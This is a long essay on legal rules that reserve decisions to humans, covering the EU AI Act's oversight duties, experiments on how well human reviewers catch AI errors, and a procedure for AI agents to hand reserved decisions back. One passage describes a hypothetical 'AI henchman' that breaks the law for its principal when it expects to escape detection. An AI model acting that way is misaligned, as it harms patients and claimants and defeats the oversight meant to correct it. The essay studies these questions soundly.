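The French ruling doesn't exclude all machine learning. A model that learned from past cases and then stays fixed until an official approves a new version does not revise its own rules while in use. An agent built on a language model could pass that part of the test if the authority froze the version and the agent did not carry lessons from one case to the next. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle, because nobody wrote down in advance the criteria the model uses to weigh a letter. An authority would be safer letting such an agent prepare the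 file than decide the case.

### Signs of an implied reservation

If a statute doesn't say whether a machine may decide, its wording may still show that the legislature meant a person to do so. The most common sign is discretion. The Australian drafting office's examples include granting a licence, starting an investigation and judging the public interest. It warns that a program may apply fixed criteria where the law requires an official to consider each case on its merits. Machines can still lawfully do some discretionary work. In Germany a red traffic light counts as an administrative order to stop. Officials used their discretion when they chose the junction and programmed the light, which then gives orders without them. This works because the order is the same for everybody who arrives, and it would not work for a waiver that depends on why one person paid late.

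A statute may instead refer to an official's state of mind, by requiring that the official "is satisfied" of something or by making a power depend on something being so "in the opinion of" the official. The ATO could waive Pintarich's interest only if the Commissioner was "satisfied" that, for example, special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. The majority remarked that nobody had reached that state of mind, which might have been a further reason to find no decision. But Australian visa decisions also depend on whether the Minister is "satisfied", and under section 495A programs grant simple travel authorisations without an officer. The question the official must settle probably matters more than the word "satisfied", since checking whether a passport is valid, which a program can do, is different from judging whether a waiver would be fair.

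Naming an office-holder in a statute is weaker evidence than it looks that a human must decide, since ministers and commissioners have always acted through their staff. In Pintarich's case, the power had passed from the Commissioner to a Deputy Commissioner and then to Celantano. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

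The sign is much stronger if the statute adds the word "personally", as some powers in the Migration Act do. In *Davis* (2023), the High Court of Australia held that departmental staff had exceeded their power by screening out requests for the Minister to use such a power, because they were judging the public interest themselves. An AI agent almost certainly may not screen out those requests either.

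A requirement for a professional licence implies a human decision-maker, because only a person can hold one. California's older rule that "no individual" without a licence may refuse care is an example. But licensing reserves treatment to humans more firmly than it reserves each earlier step. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result that no clinician has to interpret. An eye specialist would otherwise do this work, but the device only tells patients whether to see a specialist, who then diagnoses and treats them.

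A duty to hear someone suggests that the listener can still change their mind. German law is a partial counter-example. It generally requires an authority to hear people before issuing an act that interferes with their rights, but allows it to skip the hearing when it issues acts by automatic means. The authority must still take into account relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. A machine can therefore lawfully decide without a hearing, but the law does not treat the machine as having held one.

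In every example except the traffic light, a law or regulator had approved the machine's role in advance. So the signs are reasonable grounds for presuming that when a statute doesn't mention machines, it requires a human to decide, unless the legislature says otherwise. They matter mainly for public authorities, which need a legal power for each decision. A shop needs no statute to let it refuse refunds by software, although a law such as Article 22 may forbid it.

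### The case for reading silence as permission

The opposing view is that a statute that does not mention machines should be read as allowing them, unless automation would cause harm or defeat the statute's purpose. Kerr's remark that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with technology is close to this view, and courts often apply old statutory words to inventions unknown to their drafters. Legislatures are also slow. If every silent statute required a person to decide, an authority might have to wait for an amendment before a program could register a dog whose owner had filled in the form and paid the fee, and the delay would benefit nobody.

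A strict rule that only human decisions count also harms people who relied on a favourable automated decision, as it harmed Pintarich.

The 29 Australian provisions are the main argument against treating a statute's silence as permission to automate. If silence were enough, Parliament would not have needed to keep authorising computers one statute at a time. Drafters often spell out what the law already allows, to prevent lawsuits, but this explains a few such provisions better than it explains 29 and a drafting rule that requires them. A test of harm also lets the authority that wants to automate make the first judgment about whether automation is harmful. The government judged Robodebt acceptable before the scheme failed in court.

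Kerr's dissent supports the permissive view less than it may appear to. He argued that an official letter can be a decision even if the official did not mean what it says, not that a silent statute allows a program to decide. As the *Baumgarten* judges emphasised, whether something is a decision is a separate question from whether it is lawful. An automated refusal could therefore count as a decision that a court can review, even if the statute allowed only a person to make it. Keeping the questions separate protects people who rely on a letter without giving authorities permission to replace their staff with programs.

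The two approaches agree on the dog registration and on whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. They differ on decisions like the waiver of interest. A court that looked for harm might let a program grant small waivers and send possible refusals to an officer, since a grant harms only the treasury. A court that followed the wording would want an officer for both, because the Commissioner must be satisfied in either case. The first result is more sensible for a few hundred dollars, but for $335,000 even the ATO's own policy required a more senior officer.

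## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and experiments on human reviewers

When a statute doesn't mention machines, judges have to infer whether a person must decide. The EU's AI Act does specify a role for people, which is to oversee "high-risk" systems rather than make their decisions. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to education and public authorities' decisions on essential benefits and health services. For health insurance, it lists only assessing risk and setting prices. A private insurer's agent that refuses a back operation is therefore probably not high-risk under Annex III, but an agent that does the same for a public health service probably is.

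### What an overseer must be able to do

The oversight duty is in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online with the amendments of July 2026. It mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and decide in any particular situation not to use the system. An employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool can become the provider under Article 25, and would then have to meet these design duties itself.

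Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This matters little for a credit score, which is calculated before anyone reads it. But a benefits office's AI agent might refuse a claim by changing the record, cancelling the next payment and then writing to the claimant. If an official stops it before it writes, the claimant loses the money without learning why. A safe design would have the agent cancel the payment last, or restore it when someone interrupts the process.

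Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when the system recommends a decision that a person will take. This requires less of them than Colorado's law, which forbids reviewers to default to the output. A doctor who knows about automation bias can still approve refusals as quickly as Cigna's doctors did.

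The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example when a camera picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to Recital 73, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, these people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where authorities have the most use for such systems.

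Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation of a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. For all other high-risk systems, it requires only that an overseer be able to intervene.

### The deployer's staff, explanations and the new dates

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support presumably includes enough time, but the Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

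Article 86 of the Act, as reproduced by RGPD, gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

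Article 86 could close the gap in the GDPR for people whose application a loan officer really considers, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. An applicant could ask what part the score played even if the officer spent an hour on the file.

Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a week before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market also have a grace period.

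The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so people may already be able to rely on it. But a deployer could argue that a system cannot count as high-risk before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### People, machines and both together

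All these rules are based on the assumption that a person improves the result, or at least catches the worst mistakes. The EU's data protection supervisor says that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against biased or wrong automated decisions (EDPS, 2025). Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly on tasks with a known right answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

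People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does when confirming or reversing a refusal.

A legislature that requires a human reviewer has to ask whether the machine does better with the reviewer than without, whereas a hospital considering a diagnostic tool wants to know whether its doctors will do better with it. In experiments, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own where the AI was better than people at the task (effect size −0.54), but the combination beat both where people were better (0.46).

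One team in the sample used the same interface for spotting fake hotel reviews and for classifying pictures of birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

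For a law that requires human review, the reviewer's competence therefore matters more than the mere presence of a human. An orthopaedic surgeon may well improve an agent's decisions on back operations, while a doctor from another field may make them worse. The experiments ended in mid-2023 and models have improved since, so a reviewer who improved decisions then may no longer improve those of a current model.

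But results differed very widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular insurer or benefits office. The studies also measured accuracy and similar kinds of performance, and could not measure the value of having a named person who has to answer for a refusal.

### The lending and hiring experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment.

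The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

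Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They worked alone, with the generic AI, or with the fair one. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The table below compares the results of the professionals' choices with those of always following the AI. It shows the average repayment on a 100-point loan for lending and the average number of correct sums for hiring.

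| | Professionals' choices | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection among applicants, and the AI didn't help them. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

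The professionals rejected most of the generic AI's useful advice, but its biases still influenced whom they chose. Working alone, they slightly favoured women, choosing them over otherwise similar men about 54% of the time. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, although one passage of the longer report describes only a smaller advantage for women. The generic AI also put Italians at a disadvantage.

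The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning, and rated the two as equally fair. Article 14 relies on overseers who "remain aware" of a system's weaknesses, but telling the professionals about a weakness made no measurable difference in this experiment.

The experiment also weakens a test that courts and regulators might want to use, which is to treat frequent departures from the software as evidence that a company's staff think for themselves. The professionals in the experiment departed from it almost half the time, but their choices were no better than chance. How much they said they had relied on the AI also did not match how often they followed it, so a reviewer's signed statement that she considered the case independently may be equally unreliable.

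The experiment was artificial, though. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, in broad categories, and couldn't read a file or phone a former employer. An experienced underwriter with a full file might do much better. The AI's lead is probably also exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants it later graded.

The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wants its staff to correct a biased system would have to tell them that doing so is part of their job.

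### Doctors and language models

The older experiments used scoring programs or image classifiers. Most of the newer ones with professionals test doctors who use a language model to diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

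A later randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians work with a GPT system built for collaboration. The system commented on where its assessment agreed with the clinician's and where it differed. The clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the two collaborative groups.

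These results seem typical. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), meta-analyses from 2026 find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one, although the effects vary a lot and publication bias may inflate them. Doctors working with the model did not measurably outperform the model alone in either trial, though 70 people are too few to detect a small difference.

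Neither trial reproduced the situation that California's law on medical refusals creates. The doctors in the trials had to find a diagnosis, whereas an insurer's doctor judges someone else's request, often with a proposed refusal in front of them. The written cases also contained everything the graders considered relevant, so the trials leave out what a reviewer could learn by phoning the surgeon.

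### When the machine is wrong

For a legal safeguard, reviewers' overall accuracy matters less than what they do when the machine is wrong, because the law requires review to catch those errors. The clearest figures come from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

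Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also helped the radiologists.

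Suppose an insurer's agent proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. If the insurer's doctors resisted wrong proposals as well as the very experienced radiologists did, about 27 of those 50 patients would still be refused. If they did only as well as the inexperienced radiologists, about 40 would be. This is a rough illustration, because a refusal differs from a mammogram rating and an agent may be wrong more or less often. It suggests that a licence requirement like California's helps but leaves many mistakes uncorrected if it is the only safeguard.

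People can also perform worse with wrong advice than with no advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants were much less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than they were unaided. A psychology review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a state-of-the-art language model even when it was wrong. Fluent, confident text may make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

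The most reassuring evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists copied the assessments of a chatbot that had prepared their consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had worked without the chatbot, and the researchers concluded that the specialists had not simply adopted its text. The notes might also be similar because the chatbot mostly wrote what the specialists would have written anyway, so the trial is weaker evidence about cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

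Most experiments are also too short to show how reviewers change over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits. A benefits office that tests its reviewers only in the first week may learn little about how they will behave in the second year.

### What helped reviewers

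The best-known remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security audits that summarises this research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. *From Tool to Teammate* tested this approach with clinicians, and those who gave their opinion first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

These findings are compatible. If the AI is usually right, people who rely on it less will catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its good advice, so average accuracy may hardly change. That trade-off can be reasonable for a law meant to protect people from wrong refusals, but a company that measures only average accuracy will see no reason to accept it. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the file before knowing whether the case is contentious.

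Explanations have helped less than many people expected. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the combined human-AI result. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

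That condition is useful for anyone designing a review screen. If an agent proposes refusing a back operation because the patient has had no physiotherapy, it can link to the treatment records, and a doctor can check the claim in a minute. If the reason is that the operation is unlikely to help, a polished paragraph of reasons gives the doctor little to check, and the doctor has to work through the case from the beginning.

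Dividing the work between a person and an AI might help more than having the person check all of it. In almost all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a human made the final decision on the whole task. Only three assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance, and these showed a small gain (g = 0.22) that could easily be due to chance. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A bank could therefore focus its loan officers on those cases, if its software can recognise them.

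Training may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, cites other recent work in which doctors gained more from a language model when they had training in AI or when the model was part of a collaborative routine. The Joint Research Centre's report recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Without such feedback, reviewers cannot find out how many wrong refusals they approve.

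*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including whether the interface adds deliberate friction, whether it shows several possible outputs instead of one, and whether more than one person oversees each case. The questions are sensible, but the support for a second reviewer is mostly intuitive. Uber's two-person review did not convince the Amsterdam judges. A second reviewer who can see that the first has approved has one more opinion to defer to, which may be why the AI Act requires "separate" verification of biometric matches.

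### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that such rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, insist on human discretion or require meaningful human input. In his view, people cannot do what these policies expect of them, yet the policies make it acceptable for a government to use a flawed algorithm because a human is nominally in control. He argues that this reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and lets the agency and the software vendor blame the official who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

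Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

The lending and hiring experiment supports Green's main point, since professionals who knew that their AI could discriminate did not prevent the discrimination. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is another supporting example, because it cites human involvement to defend its automated fraud checks. But Green's argument is weaker where the algorithm is more accurate than the officials it assists. Rejecting the algorithm because officials cannot oversee it properly would leave claimants with less accurate decisions.

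Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also criticise laws that add a human carelessly, but they conclude that lawmakers should design the human's role better. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering phrase for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume the result will have the strengths of both. The combination can fail in its own ways, for instance when the person stops paying attention because the machine is usually right.

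They want lawmakers to decide what role the human should play and regulate the whole system accordingly. The human may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, treat the person affected with dignity, justify the decision or slow the process down. Each role needs different conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs time, expertise and information that the machine lacks. Someone who takes responsibility needs real authority and should be named in the decision letter, as California requires when an insurer refuses care.

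Article 14 defines the purpose of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is mainly a matter of correcting mistakes, so the experimental evidence on reviewers' accuracy applies to it directly. Low accuracy is a serious weakness in that role, but it matters much less when an official's job is to hear a claimant out.

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes that human experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal, much as higher courts review lower ones. Experts would have more time for each case, and the person appealing could supply facts that the algorithm lacked. But the proposal depends on people appealing, and UnitedHealth's patients allegedly almost never did.

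A large organisation could meet Green's demand for evidence without much difficulty. A benefits office, for example, could mix 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into its reviewers' normal work, count how many they reverse, and repeat the test every few months. It would have to withdraw the wrong recommendations before they reached a claimant. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but not to check whether those people catch mistakes.

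## How an AI agent can recognise a reserved decision and hand it back

The laws discussed so far put their duties on insurers, lenders, employers and public authorities. California words its ban on medical denials as a command to the software, which "shall not deny", but only the insurer can pay a penalty for a breach. Still, an AI agent is often the first to reach the point where a person must decide, and it may be unsupervised at that point. Some legal scholars want the agent itself to recognise that it must stop there, while others would leave this to the organisation that uses it.

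### Whose job it is to know the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even when instructed to. The law would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights, and would require developers to design agents that comply. The article contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) and breaks the law whenever that helps the principal and it expects to get away with it. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, as the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, a henchman working for a health insurer would have reason to refuse claims unlawfully, because it would expect few refusals to be challenged.

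O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier proposals assumed, because current models can read and reason about statutes "with some reliability". They think future agents should also be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. This matters for implied reservations, because a programmer can block every medical denial but can hardly list in advance every statute in which the word "satisfied" means that an official has to make up their mind.

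The proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law. It ranks core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, well above niche rules, and leaves open whether private companies should have to use law-following agents. California's rules on insurers' reviews are probably niche by that standard, but they still seem worth including because an agent can easily comply by stopping and passing on the file, and the person a breach would harm is usually not there to object.

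The rival view is that compliance is the deployer's job. Several scholars would hold a company liable for its agent's wrongs much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, which would give the company a reason to keep the agent within the law. The deployer also knows things that an agent may not find in the file, such as whether an employer pays for its own health plan, which exception to Article 22 the company relies on, and which of its staff hold a licence. It can withhold the template for refusal letters, which is more reliable than trusting the agent not to use it. An agent that misreads a statute may also repeat the mistake in 10,000 cases before anyone notices.

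O'Keefe and colleagues accept liability as a complement but doubt that it is enough when violations are hard to detect, the company cannot pay, or immunity protects the state and its officials. Weak enforcement also makes liability less effective, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half a full-time post to enforce its new law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that the proposal is based on agency law, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law. A Californian claims clerk without a licence may not refuse to cover an operation, even if her manager tells her to, and she can object or resign. If an AI agent that is not bound by the same rule replaces her, the insurer loses one of the people who could have stopped the refusal.

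There are also objections of principle. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that obeying laws written for humans may not be enough, because some conduct that is harmless in people is harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems, and that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to machines. The judges in *Pintarich* also met this second difficulty when they looked for a mental process behind a computer-generated letter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the discussions of more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) nevertheless considers it reckless to wait for a solution.

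The deployer can list the decisions it knows are reserved for humans and withhold the tools for carrying them out, and the agent can watch for reserved decisions that aren't on the list. The deployer remains responsible either way.

An agent may also be unsure what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss letting it predict how a court would decide, since its own opinion might be eccentric. American federal courts do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would rule. The agent's prediction would have to ignore improper influences on the court, such as its own chances of hiding evidence from the judge. Prediction also works badly for rules that seldom reach a court, and California's ban seems to be one of them so far. But an agent that doubts whether it may take a decision has an option that most people with a legal question lack. If the law might reserve the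 decision, the agent can pass it to someone who is certainly entitled to take it, without settling whether the law does reserve it.

The article also suggests that courts could set aside acts of agents that do not follow the law. If legislatures apply this to reserved decisions, they should let only the person affected invoke it. A patient would benefit if a machine's refusal were void, but a taxpayer in Pintarich's position would lose the waiver he had relied on if it were void.

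### What AI developers require

AI developers' contracts contain rules about human approval, and some are stricter than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers AI recommendations in eleven "high-risk" areas, including credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. Before a customer acts on such a recommendation, someone with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

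Colorado's law allows a Denver landlord to let software refuse an applicant and offer human review afterwards. If the landlord's agent runs on an Anthropic model, the contract requires human review before the refusal. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy Update* applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see, not to business-to-business uses, so it was unclear whether they covered an insurer's back office. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation.

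Where the law permits, Anthropic does not require prior human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered or granting a public benefit. A partial approval does not qualify, which matches the better reading of California's law. Loan approvals are not exempt, so a bank would need a person to review them as well as refusals. The requirements also do not apply when the model carries out a decision a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without judging the individual.

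OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The version from a year earlier referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new version lists actions, decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services, so it is harder to argue that sending a letter or changing a record was only a technical step. OpenAI does not specify who must review an action or when. A company could claim that a check afterwards is enough, although the more natural reading is that a person must review the action first. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent, similarly bars automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

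Both companies leave legal compliance to their customers. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, and OpenAI warns that its rules do not replace legal requirements. A customer that breaks either company's rules can lose access to its models. A patient or tenant affected by a decision is not a party to the contract and would have trouble finding out which model the customer used.

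Anthropic also publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a description of how its Claude models should behave, and uses it in training them. The document compares the companies that build on Claude to employers whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow, unless they involve something like illegal conduct or serious harm to others. Some protections, such as never facilitating clearly illegal actions against "users", cover only the people who interact with Claude, so they don't cover a patient whose file an agent handles in the background. A more general principle applies to her, which the document illustrates with a contractor who builds what clients want but does not violate the safety codes that protect other people.

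Under the constitution, Claude should not cause severe or irreversible harm even if asked, and should not check in more often than necessary on simple tasks. An agent in an insurer's claims department has to follow both principles, but it cannot learn from them that approving a scan and refusing one fall under different rules.

Regulators' tests for human involvement, such as those in the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, apply whether the recommendation comes from a spreadsheet or an AI agent.

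### A procedure for recognising reserved decisions

The following procedure combines the rules and rulings described above. It is not a legal test, and an agent that follows it could still break the law. The deployer's lawyers can work through most of it in advance for each type of task.

1. Find the act that changes someone's position.
2. Look for express words about who may take that decision.
3. If there are none, look for signs of an implied reservation.
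4. Work out which of the five forms of rule applies, and so when a person must act.
5. Check whether a person with authority has examined the case.

An agent should first compare the affected person's situation before and after its planned action. Stopping a payment changes that situation, while reading a file does not. Failing to act can also change it, for example when an authorisation for nursing care expires because nobody renewed it. So can an output that someone else will follow. The SCHUFA ruling treated a score as a decision when banks relied on it heavily, so an agent that rates people needs to know how recipients use its ratings.

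In the second step, the agent should check the exact verbs in the law. California's list of forbidden acts includes "deny", "delay" and "modify", so an agent that searches only for rules on refusals would miss the last two. The agent should also check company documents, since UnitedHealth's had stated that physicians and clinical staff would decide claims. It then has to establish which law applies. If the patient file does not show whether the health plan is insured in California or funded by an employer, the agent should ask, or follow the stricter rule until it knows.

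If the law does not mention machines, the agent looks for signs that the legislature assumed a person would decide, such as discretion, an official's state of mind, a licence, a duty to hear someone, or the word "personally". For a public authority, one clear sign should be enough for the agent to stop, unless another provision authorises automated decisions, as section 495A of Australia's Migration Act does. A private company needs no statutory power to refuse a customer, so its agent can concentrate on express rules and licences for most decisions.

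The agent's next step depends on the form of the rule. If the law reserves the decision to a qualified human, the agent prepares the file and stops. It also stops if the law bans solely automated decisions, unless the deployer has recorded a valid exception. If the law only requires review on request, the agent may decide, as long as its notice tells the person how to get the review and somebody is ready to carry it out. If the law requires human oversight, the agent may continue while a competent person can interrupt it. The agent treats an implied reservation the same way as an express one, even though it may be less sure that the implied one exists.

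Before the agent treats an approval in the system as completing the last step, it should be able to see who approved, whether that person had the authority or licence, whether they opened the evidence, and whether they could have chosen otherwise. If a fraud reviewer clicked "confirm" six seconds after receiving a score, the agent should return the case and state what appears to be missing. It does not need to judge whether a doctor's medical opinion is right. It is odd for software to check whether the people overseeing it were diligent, and some managers will switch the check off. The deployer could have the agent send these queries to a compliance officer instead of disputing the approval with the person who gave it.

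### Five tasks in one queue

Suppose an outsourcing firm's agent works through a single queue of tasks for a Californian health plan, a German bank, a ride-hailing platform in the Netherlands and the Australian Taxation Office. It has access to each client's records and letters. It handles its first five tasks as follows.

| Task | Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a scan in California | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, but the list omits approval | Approves the request if it can approve all of it |
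| Deny a scan in California | A licensed professional must decide | Hands the file to a doctor |
| Refuse a loan in Germany | Article 22 bans solely automated refusals outside its exceptions | Refuses only under an exception the bank has recorded; otherwise asks a loan officer to decide |
| Close a driver's account in the Netherlands | Article 22 again, and a symbolic review does not count | Hands the case to an employee who can hear the driver |
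| Waive interest on a tax debt in Australia | The Commissioner must be "satisfied" that a ground for waiving it exists | Hands the request to an officer with enough authority, whichever outcome looks right |

The two scans show why the agent must check the outcome as well as the subject. If it expects to approve a request but finds that it can approve a scan of only one knee, not both, the decision becomes a modification and goes to the doctor. The agent cannot avoid this by approving one knee and leaving the request for the other open without a deadline, since that would probably be a delay.

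An agent handling a bank loan cannot determine for itself whether automation is necessary for the contract. That question concerns the bank's whole lending business, so its lawyers should answer it once, in writing, and the agent then checks for their answer. The agent must also pass a file to a loan officer if health data could affect the outcome, because the contract exception alone does not cover such data.

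The driver's case is the most urgent because, if the fraud is real, it may continue while the agent waits. Suspending the account in the meantime does not solve this if the Dutch regulator is right that a temporary suspension is itself a decision. The platform needs an employee on call who can phone the driver on a Friday night. If it cannot afford that, it should ask its lawyers beforehand whether a very short hold would count as a significant effect, rather than leave the agent to decide during a suspected fraud.

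With the tax request, unlike the scans, an automatic yes is no safer than an automatic no. An automatic approval of a scan gives the patient what she asked for, but the tax office might later disown an automatic waiver, as it disowned Pintarich's letter. The agent should therefore send nothing about the interest until an officer has decided, not even a template whose wording could suggest a waiver.

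### Weighing the doubtful cases

For some tasks, it will still be unclear after all five steps whether the law reserves the decision. One approach is for the agent to hand the decision back when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the law reserves the decision, *H* is the average harm when the agent takes a reserved decision itself, and *B* is the burden of handing it back.

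Suppose the scan code on a bill does not match the diagnosis. As with Cigna's PxDx, the mismatch may be a typing error or a question of medical necessity, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that it is the latter. Handing the bill to a doctor costs $60, which covers 20 minutes' work and some administration. If the agent wrongly makes the decision itself, the harm averages $2,000, because some patients pay for a scan they needed and the insurer has to reopen the case.

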